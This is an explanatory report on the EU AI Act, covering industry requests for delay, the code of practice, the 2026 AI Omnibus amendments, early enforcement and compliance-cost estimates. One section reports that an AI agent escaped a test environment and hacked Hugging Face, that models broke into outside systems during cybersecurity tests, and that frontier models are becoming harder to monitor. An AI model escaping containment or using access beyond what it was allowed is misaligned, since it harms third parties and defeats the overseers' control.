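| Founders and investors, 30 June | Yes | Until the rules were clear |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Yes | Two years |
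| European Digital SME Alliance, undated | No | High-risk duties until at least August 2027 |

### Late instructions and fixed dates

The best argument for delay was that the practical instructions the Act had promised companies were late, while the dates for complying had not changed. The code was due three months before the duties applied but came out only 23 days before, and the guidelines came out 15 days before. The technical standards for high-risk systems were due in August 2025 and slipped into 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI.

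This is a strong case for postponing the high-risk rules, since small companies in particular need standards to know what an acceptable risk management system looks like. It is much weaker for general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk point out that the duties are in the Act, not the code, and that developers had known about them for a year. Developers also could not be fined until August 2026. The Act already gave models on the market until August 2027 to comply, the same date a two-year pause would have set, so the pause would mainly have helped companies releasing new models.

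The request also came too late to be practical, because changing the dates required amending the Act. The sustainability postponement was unusually fast but still took about seven weeks. On 3 July, the rules for general-purpose models were just over four weeks from taking effect, and the Commission did not plan to present its package of digital amendments until the end of the year. The signatories may have hoped for an informal promise not to enforce the rules, or for later changes.

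### The opposing letter

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics, urged the Commission to enforce the Act as planned. The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer group BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory. They warned in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that even "targeted changes" could weaken people's rights. They cited as a precedent the sustainability rules, where they thought simplification had gone much further than promised. Their concern was realistic, because the companies had said they wanted simpler rules as well as a delay.

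They also wrote that industry was "mainly responsible" for the late standards and should not benefit from the delay. Company experts do help draft standards, but the letter gives no example of anyone deliberately slowing the work. The charge also doesn't explain why the code was late, since independent experts wrote it, although companies' objections to the drafts helped delay it.

Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk made the more practical point that a pause would penalise companies that had already prepared. Both had ties to the rule-making. Caroli had worked for Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in drafting the code. IAPP reported that Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, thought a short delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

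### The Commission's answer

The Commission had sounded more open to delay a month before the letters. At the ministers' meeting in June, Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She added that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Bertuzzi reported a few days later that the Commission's internal discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

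On 4 July, the day after the initiative's letter, a journalist asked whether the Commission would stop the clock. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a stop, a grace period and a pause. "These are legal deadlines," he said, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). Parliament and Council had set the deadlines in the Act, and the Commission had to enforce them.

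News reports treated this as a flat refusal, which it was for the duties beginning in August, but it was less final for the high-risk rules. Another journalist reminded Regnier that Virkkunen had told Politico that week that she would decide in August on a pause, depending on the standards. He did not contradict her, and said only that the standards would be ready "when they will be ready" and that they mattered mainly for high-risk systems. The Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

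Regnier also offered companies help, including an AI service desk and discussions about when signatories would have to implement the code. The Commission was considering the end of 2025 for implementation, and Kroet reported that Google and other companies had asked for a grace period. The legal date stayed the same, but the Commission later promised to be lenient with signatories for the first year, which in practice gave them something close to a grace period.

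### Requests in 2026

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a 2026 paper in the German lobby register, calls for suspending the whole framework, explicitly including general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Unlike the 2025 letters, it asked the EU to suspend duties that already applied. The paper is not an open letter, and its text does not name an author.

Other industry requests that year were narrower. In a joint statement in April, BSA and other associations asked for a 12-month grace period on the duty to label AI-generated content, for both new systems and those already on the market. That duty is separate from developers' obligations for general-purpose models.

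## What happened once the rules applied

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a month after European companies asked for a two-year delay. Most of the large developers that had objected to the rules signed the code of practice. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. By early December 2026 it had sent questions to dozens of companies but had not announced a fine or ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

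### Who signed the code of practice

Euronews reported that about 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Some small organisations, such as Accexible, were on an earlier version of the list but not the later one. The Commission gives no reason, but they may have found that they had no duties as developers.

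Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final version created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach when it signed the safety chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also have not signed the code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

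| Company | Earlier objection | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed mandatory outside testing (2023); said the draft code went beyond the Act (2025) | Signed |
| Microsoft | Wanted references to independent experts removed (2023); said the draft code went beyond the Act (2025) | Signed |
| OpenAI | Said it might leave the EU if it could not comply (2023) | Signed |
| Mistral | Opposed any rules on models themselves (2023); asked for a two-year delay (2025) | Signed |
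| Black Forest Labs | Asked for a two-year delay (2025) | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Wanted the law to cover only applications (2023) | Signed |
| xAI | Objected to the copyright provisions (2025) | Signed the safety chapter |
| Meta | Called the draft code unworkable (2025) | Refused |

Most of these companies had complained about the rules and then signed a code that set them out in detail. They could have signed without changing their minds. Mistral, for example, may still have preferred the duties to start in 2027, but once they applied in 2025, the code was the easiest way to comply. The signatures do make it harder to believe that the code was impossible to follow.

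While writing the code, the drafters had dropped the check on training data from third parties and cut back what developers must publish. Meta still did not sign. Google signed after casting doubt on whether it would, and the concessions may have helped persuade it, though it also had other reasons.

Meta did sign a separate voluntary EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed it, but xAI is not on the list.

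### The legal effect of refusing

A company that refuses the code has the same duties but has to prove in a different way that it has met them. Under the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission assesses whether the company's alternative means of compliance are adequate.

If Google and Meta each release a model above the compute threshold, Google can show that it complies by following the code, which the Commission and the AI Board have already accepted as adequate. Meta has to design its own method of assessing the risks and persuade officials that it works. xAI can rely on the code for safety, but has to find its own way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

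Signatories also get regular contact with the regulator. In January 2026 they held the first meeting of a task force chaired by the AI Office (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Its members, which include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, discuss guidance, technical developments and research. The task force could help the AI Office apply the code consistently, but it also lets companies argue for a lenient reading of provisions they failed to remove.

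### How the AI Omnibus became law

The companies had more success with the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, part of a wider package on digital law. Lawmakers separated this part from the data protection proposals and hurried it through, because the main high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026.

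The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to change. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

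White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with the duties starting earlier if standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed.

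The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for more than this. They wanted a delay until at least 12 months after the standards or other guidance became available. Under the adopted law, the duties will begin on the fixed dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

Manufacturers and companies that use AI gained more from the other changes than model developers did. The law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the Commission add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules instead (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It also narrows the meaning of "safety component", so software that only improves a machine's performance is less likely to count as high-risk. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must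 support them in learning about it.

### Amendments that affect model developers

The Omnibus left developers' main duties in place and did not move the start of enforcement, although Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act. Several amendments still affect these companies:

- *Supervision.* The AI Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It oversees ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI made both the application and the model. If a small company builds a CV-sorting tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority oversees the tool.
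- *Investigations.* The AI Office can carry out on-site inspections, accept binding commitments from companies and impose periodic penalty payments.
- *Marking generated content.* Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video they generate. Newer systems had to do so from the start.
- *New bans.* From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people.

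Under the first two changes, described in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a company with its own model and chatbot deals mostly with one regulator instead of 27, which makes conflicting interpretations less likely. But that regulator also has stronger powers. National authorities still supervise some uses by the police, border agencies, courts and financial institutions, as well as AI in regulated products and certain other high-risk systems.

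The grace period for marking content is a useful test of the industry's influence, because its request, the Commission's proposal and the final law are all public. BSA and other associations asked for 12 months for both new and existing systems. The Commission proposed six months for existing systems only. Lawmakers shortened that period and gave new systems none. EUbusiness reports the final period as three months, but the 2 December deadline is four months after the duty began.

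### The January 2026 comparison

Two months after the Commission published its proposal, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared it with what technology companies and their associations had asked for. Most of the industry quotations come from submissions to the Commission's consultation on the package, so they predate the proposal and anyone can check them. Three of the comparisons concern the AI Act.

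A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, but the 2024 Act required it to register that decision in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to delete this duty. DigitalEurope had asked to abolish registration altogether, and Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, had asked for almost exactly the exemption the Commission proposed. Campaign groups objected that outsiders would no longer know which companies had exempted themselves. The objection is strong, because a rejected job applicant can hardly challenge a company's decision to exempt itself without knowing about it.

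The second comparison is about sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in limited circumstances to detect and correct bias. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models. According to the groups, the Commission proposed to extend it to all AI systems. They fear companies will use the exception to collect more sensitive data, and they cite research suggesting that statistical corrections for bias often don't work. Google argued that developers need such data to find out whether a model treats people unfairly. A developer testing whether a model marks down applicants from one ethnic group does need some information on ethnicity, but it may not need to collect it from real users.

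The groups quote CCIA, DigitalEurope and Meta on the third subject, delay. In the quoted passages, DigitalEurope asked to delay only the high-risk rules, CCIA asked to delay the Act's implementation in general, and Meta called for a pause in both implementation and enforcement. The groups present all three requests as matches for the Commission's proposal, but the general-purpose rules kept their dates, so CCIA and Meta got only part of what they asked for.

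The groups also write that the delay lets companies release risky systems "without any safeguards". This is an exaggeration, since the Act's bans, transparency rules and duties on model developers still apply, as do EU data protection and product safety laws.

Several of the Commission's proposals closely resembled industry requests. The wording on registration is the best evidence of influence because Dot Europe's request was so specific. The evidence that industry influenced the delay is weaker, because the standards were late and several governments had also asked for more time. The groups that compared the requests with the proposal did not set out to count those the Commission turned down, and they made the comparison months before Parliament and the Council changed the proposal.

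### Complaints that the changes did too little

The campaign groups noted in January that technology lobbyists were already calling for further deregulation of the Act, and linked to a December 2025 statement in which CCIA urged governments not to let simplification stall. The 2026 paper in the German lobby register went furthest, calling for the whole framework to be suspended.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, made a similar complaint from outside industry. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. White & Case also found that the longer deadlines do not materially reduce the work companies must eventually do.

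These assessments describe the rules as they will stand in 2028, when the postponed duties are due to apply. The campaign groups counted the delay itself as a loss, because people applying for jobs or loans will have less protection in the meantime. They also expected companies to use the extra time to lobby for weaker rules, and the paper in the German register contains such a request.

### The AI Office's first requests

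During the first year of the duties, before enforcement began, the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while officials pressed Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried them. IAPP reported that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that from August 2026 the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

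The AI Office expected its informal dialogues with developers to intensify after August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The Commission can now also formally demand documents and other information. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. When it evaluates a model, it can request access through an API or by other means, including source code. Its strongest measures are recalls and fines.

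The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is for companies that build on other developers' models. For example, the maker of a CV-sorting tool can report a model developer that withholds information the toolmaker needs, though this means complaining about a supplier its product depends on.

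The Commission first used its formal powers in late August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

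The Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), it contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many others had published only summaries with little detail.

In 2023, Microsoft, Google and Meta failed to keep a disclosure duty on training data out of the Act. Three years later, many developers were disclosing little or nothing, so rights holders had gained less in practice than the legal text suggests. Some of these developers may have been acting lawfully, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The requests should show how many developers the later deadline covered.

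### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Just before enforcement began, two incidents gave the Commission a much more serious matter to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to officials cited by Foo (2026), both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public.

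Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

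By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

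Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. A developer could argue that this duty applies only once the model is on the market, and no court has decided the question.

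The dispute gives new importance to Microsoft's 2023 request to exempt models that a developer had not placed on the market. Product-safety laws often exempt products that are not yet on the market, so the Act's research exemption is not evidence that Microsoft's request succeeded. But the exemption could now determine whether the Commission can act when a model causes harm before its release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code but still faced these questions. The Commission had promised to treat signatories leniently only for the first year, which has ended.

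### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Four months is too short to judge the AI Office, because it has to gather evidence before it can justify a fine. Its early choices suggest that it is willing to use formal powers against large American companies, but it has not yet shown that it can verify their claims.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They also think the discretion the Act leaves developers could weaken the limits on agents. The groups behind the November 2026 letter on enforcement wrote that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has some outside help, including a scientific panel of 60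 independent experts.

### What developers ask for now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Their companies still did not support detailed European rules. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that after the hacking incidents, leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were pressing for industry-led safety standards in the EU and more coordination on the pace of development.

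A company can consistently want both. A developer gains little by slowing down alone if its rivals carry on, and the Act does not limit how fast anyone develops new models. Writing technical standards also requires people who know how the models work, and many of them work at the companies.

Google's position resembles the one it took in October 2023, when it proposed that the Commission draw up a code of practice with industry and AI experts. If companies lead the work on standards, they will have a large say in what counts as an adequate test. Unlike the code, a European standard gives developers that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the duties it covers.

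Anthropic's position is more mixed. In a November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to make outside testing mandatory and let governments block risky training. Google had opposed mandatory outside testing three years earlier, and the EU code requires it only of companies that sign.

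## Estimates of what compliance costs

Since 2023, companies have called the Act's burden on general-purpose models disproportionate, but they have rarely quantified it. The best-known figures, which industry representatives still quote, come from a 2021 dispute about high-risk systems, when the draft law had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

### How researchers put a price on a law

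The Commission and almost all EU governments use the Standard Cost Model, which works roughly like this:

1. List everything a company has to do to comply, such as checking data or writing instructions.
2. Estimate the hours each task takes and multiply them by an hourly wage.
3. Add whatever the company has to buy, such as security tests.
4. Subtract the work that companies would do anyway, known as "business as usual".
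5. Multiply the result by the number of products the rule covers.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to the requirements the Commission was planning for high-risk AI. CEPS, ICF and Wavestone carried out the study under a Commission contract. CEPS and Wavestone later helped the AI Office organise the drafting of the code of practice.

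The researchers' reference product, which could be a CV-sorting tool, cost €170,000 to develop. They expected its maker to spend 343 hours a year on compliance, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour, the average wage in the information and communication sector. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, bringing the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

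Staff time makes up four fifths of that total, so the result depends heavily on the assumed wage. Most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the total would be about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost. The researchers left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and estimated certification separately at €16,800 to €23,000 per product.

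The discount for business as usual was mostly guesswork, because the researchers had no data on how much of the work companies already did. They used each industry's reliance on data as a stand-in. They assumed that the IT industry, the best prepared, would avoid half the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up. Under these assumptions, the average discount would reach 36% by 2025, reducing the cost of the CV tool to €18,629 a year.

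The Commission used much lower numbers in its impact assessment. According to a summary published with the European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, meeting the requirements would initially cost €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Haataja and Bryson noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had left out some of the cost categories used in the study it had paid for.

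### The €31 billion claim

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far higher estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which large technology companies help fund. Mueller also warned that costs would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that investment in AI would fall by almost 20%.

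Anyone can reproduce the €31 billion figure from the tables in the Commission's study. In the higher of its two forecasts, AI spending in the EU totals about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But this calculation applies the cost of the high-risk requirements to all AI, including spam filters and film recommendations, which the Act mostly does not regulate.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's reply, says the Center ignored both the study's assumption that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and its discount for business as usual. The table below adds up the study's yearly figures under different assumptions. The 35% is Mueller's own figure for the share of the economy the high-risk rules would affect.

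| Share of AI covered | Business-as-usual discount | Forecast of AI spending | EU cost, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | High | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | High | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | High | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | No | High | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | High | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Low | €1.0 billion |

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from the share of AI that counts as high-risk. Mueller acknowledged that the debate "rests on" this share, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). He told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary, a fair criticism. Renda and colleagues wrote that nobody knew the real share, and the Commission itself expected 5% to 15%.

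His 35% is harder to defend, because he counted whole industries, including education and health. The Act covers only particular uses within them, so software that grades exams is high-risk but software that plans a school's timetable is not. Even if 35% were right, the total would be €11 billion, about a third of the published figure.

The two sides also disagreed about business as usual. The Commission argued that companies already have to make their products accurate and robust to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was less necessary. A Commission spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Both arguments are consistent with the discount. If most companies already do the work, the law costs them little and mainly affects those that don't.

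Mueller's estimate of up to €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk product has a better basis. CEPS thought he had probably added the study's highest cost for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 a year for maintaining it. Both figures are in the study, but they apply only to a company that has no such system. The Commission left this cost out of its own assessment because, it said, most AI companies already had a system. A start-up often won't, so €400,000 is a plausible worst case for a new company, but it isn't a good estimate for the typical one.

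The claim about investment depends on the same mistake as the €31 billion figure. If 10% of AI spending carried an extra cost of 17%, the extra cost would be 1.7% of all AI spending, which is unlikely to reduce investment by a fifth.

Nobody could check these forecasts against experience, because the main high-risk rules did not apply in any of the five years.

### The figures in circulation since 2021

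Industry representatives were still using the numbers in 2026. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the association DigitalEurope, repeated the warnings that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits. Bonefeld-Dahl also cited DigitalEurope's own estimate that the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That equals the upper estimate by Renda and colleagues for the global AI industry in 2025, while their figure for the EU was €0.7 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but if DigitalEurope took its number from the study, it used a worldwide cost in an argument about Europe.

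The same article puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. For the upper figure, it cites a study by the German AI Association that lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so Bonefeld-Dahl appears to have counted a yearly cost as an initial one.

*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, summarises an essay by a fellow of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. The essay gives a cost of about €29,300 a year per system, which is almost certainly the 2021 estimate. It also cites an April 2026 Commission figure of €23,850 to €40,400 in added costs for some high-risk systems that already have to meet safety and quality rules. If the essay reports this correctly, the Commission now expects higher costs than it did in 2021,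 at least for those systems.

None of these figures includes the cost of the duties on general-purpose models. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would regulate only products sold to end users. In their calculation, the maker of the CV tool pays for compliance and the developer of the underlying model pays nothing.

### Estimates for general-purpose models

The most detailed calculation for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*. The non-profit published it in December 2023, shortly before the final trilogue, and used it to argue for stricter rules. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text under negotiation, for models of different sizes. It expresses that cost as a percentage of a developer's total investment in the model, including chips, staff and energy.

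| | Model at 10^24 operations | GPT-4 | Model at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | about €507,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

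The researchers assumed that internal evaluation would take five extra full-time staff about three to five months, depending on the size of the model. They used San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000. They assumed that outside experts would work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, for one month with most models and three with the largest. They also accounted for fees, the time the developer's staff would spend helping the evaluators, and the chance that a model would fail and need a second evaluation, which they put at 10% for the smallest model and 75% for GPT-4.

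They called their assumptions conservative, which is fair for salaries, but the low percentages also depend on the size of the investment they divided the costs by. They counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can use the same chips for later models and for serving customers. Counting only a quarter of the hardware cost toward GPT-4 would raise compliance costs from 0.22% of the investment to about 0.7%. They also assumed €41 million in staff costs for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022, but few small developers have a budget that large.

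The estimate leaves out some duties, such as the summary of training data. It also predates the final Act, which exempts most models from the risk assessments but adds incident reporting for the top tier. Even so, the costs would have to be many times higher to matter much to a company spending hundreds of millions on a model. At ten times the estimate, compliance would still be about 2% of GPT-4's cost.

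The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the code of practice, the guidelines or the training-data template.

The companies have not supplied the missing cost estimates. On the day the final code came out, CCIA Europe called it a disproportionate burden and objected to outside evaluations, complaint procedures for rights holders and special requirements for search engines, but gave no cost figure for any of them. It also argued that the code put signatories at a disadvantage compared with companies that refused to sign. Most large developers signed anyway, so they presumably thought the advantages were worth the cost.

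Bonefeld-Dahl gave one example that does involve generative models. Employees at a large European carmaker use an internal AI platform to create 300 new apps a week, and according to the article, each app could count as a new generative model that needs its own documentation. That is very unlikely, because building an app on an existing model involves nothing close to the retraining that would make the carmaker a provider under the Commission's guidelines.

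Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked companies about their experience with the AI Act in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The study draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. Some participants came from civil society, and some of the companies worked with general-purpose models. Participants broadly supported the Act's aims but complained of high compliance costs, repeated paperwork and a heavier burden on small firms. Some companies were avoiding high-risk products.

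The researchers chose participants to cover a range of backgrounds. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. Interviews like these can identify costs that a table of tasks and wages would miss, but they can't show how common or large those costs are. The researchers did not try to estimate a total.

### A worked example

The example below uses illustrative round numbers and gives the frontier developer a much larger compliance budget than The Future Society assumed. The frontier developer spends €500 million on a model above the compute threshold, and a small provider spends €5 million on a model far below it. The middle column shows what the small provider would pay if it had the frontier developer's duties and met them with a smaller team.

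| | Frontier developer | Small provider, same duties | Small provider, duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for risk assessment and incident reporting | 20 people for a year at €300,000: €6 million | 3 people for six months at €120,000 a year: €180,000 | None |
| Computing for evaluations | €2 million | €50,000 | None |
| Outside review at €3,000 a day | 300 days: €900,000 | 30 days: €90,000 | None |
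| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | €400,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | €9.3 million | €420,000 | €100,000 |
| Share of the model's cost | 1.9% | 8.4% | 2% |

With the same duties, the small provider spends less than a twentieth as much as the frontier developer, but the share of its budget is more than four times as high, because some work takes a minimum amount of time however small the model is. The Future Society's cheapest case, about €824,000, would be 16% of the small provider's budget. This disparity supports the companies' complaint about Parliament's draft, which gave every developer the same duties. It is a much weaker argument against the final Act, in which the small provider has only the duties in the last column, and doesn't need the technical documentation if it releases the model under a qualifying open-source licence.

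The frontier developer's share depends mainly on what it would have done anyway. Large developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities. If this one would have done 70% of the work without the law, the Act adds only €2.8 million, or 0.6%. The share rises if the developer already owns its chips and counts only €100 million as the cost of this model. Total compliance spending stays the same but is then 9.3% of the model's cost.

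The length of the outside review would matter more for a small provider with the full set of duties. If reviewers needed 100 days instead of 30, the share would rise from 8.4% to 12.6%. A company that releases several similar models could reuse much of the work and pay less for each.

All these costs are small compared with what a delay might cost. If the frontier developer expects its model to earn €50 million a month, postponing the release by one month puts more than five times the compliance budget at risk. The company will earn most of that money later if its customers wait, but it may never win back those who switch to a rival.

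### Delay, uncertainty and missing benefits

Critics of the Act have good reason to say that the usual estimates miss the largest costs. The Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion estimate excludes deterred investment, slower adoption of AI and the departure of entrepreneurs because the Center could not quantify them, according to ITIF (2021). The Lexington Institute fellow argues that start-ups have to pay for compliance before they know whether a product will sell. Participants in the Bertelsmann study mentioned longer development times and sceptical investors.

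Late technical standards add to these costs. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs six to 12 months to implement a single standard. The European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the Act. The Commission accepted part of this argument in its AI Omnibus proposal, writing that the late standards could significantly increase compliance costs. However, those standards are for high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

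Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, looked at what the Act would require, and abandoned the project. If the account is accurate, this is a loss, since the camera might have saved money without reducing safety. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, so the same company might decide differently today.

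For general-purpose models, the companies would have to show that a developer held back a release in Europe because of the AI Act. Data protection law or the Digital Markets Act could also explain a late European launch. The AI Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval, so any delay it caused would come from the time needed for testing and paperwork or from the company's own caution.

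The estimates also leave out benefits. A Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor in 2021 that the rules would increase legal certainty and public trust, which would encourage companies to invest. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European start-ups. Neither offered a measurement. Some participants in the Bertelsmann study saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

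The savings to companies that build on a model would be fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a developer spends €100,000 on documentation, and 200 makers of CV-sorting tools each save €5,000 because they no longer have to test the model's limits themselves. The usual method counts the developer's €100,000 but not the €1 million saved by the toolmakers. None of the estimates includes a value for the accidents or discrimination that the rules might prevent, although preventing them is the rules' main purpose.

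### Savings claimed for the AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission estimated that its proposed amendments to the Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Eunews (2025) reported that at least €225 million a year would come from simpler rules for small and mid-sized companies, including lighter technical documentation. The proposal gives no period for the overall figure. If it is also annual, these simpler rules would account for between half and three quarters of the savings, and little of the total would go to the large model developers.

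The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. This much larger figure sometimes appears alongside estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs, but it covers the whole digital package, including changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the amendments. It described them as technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the estimated savings, in many cases building on the 2021 impact assessment for the original Act. Any errors in the 2021 figures may therefore have carried over into the new estimates.

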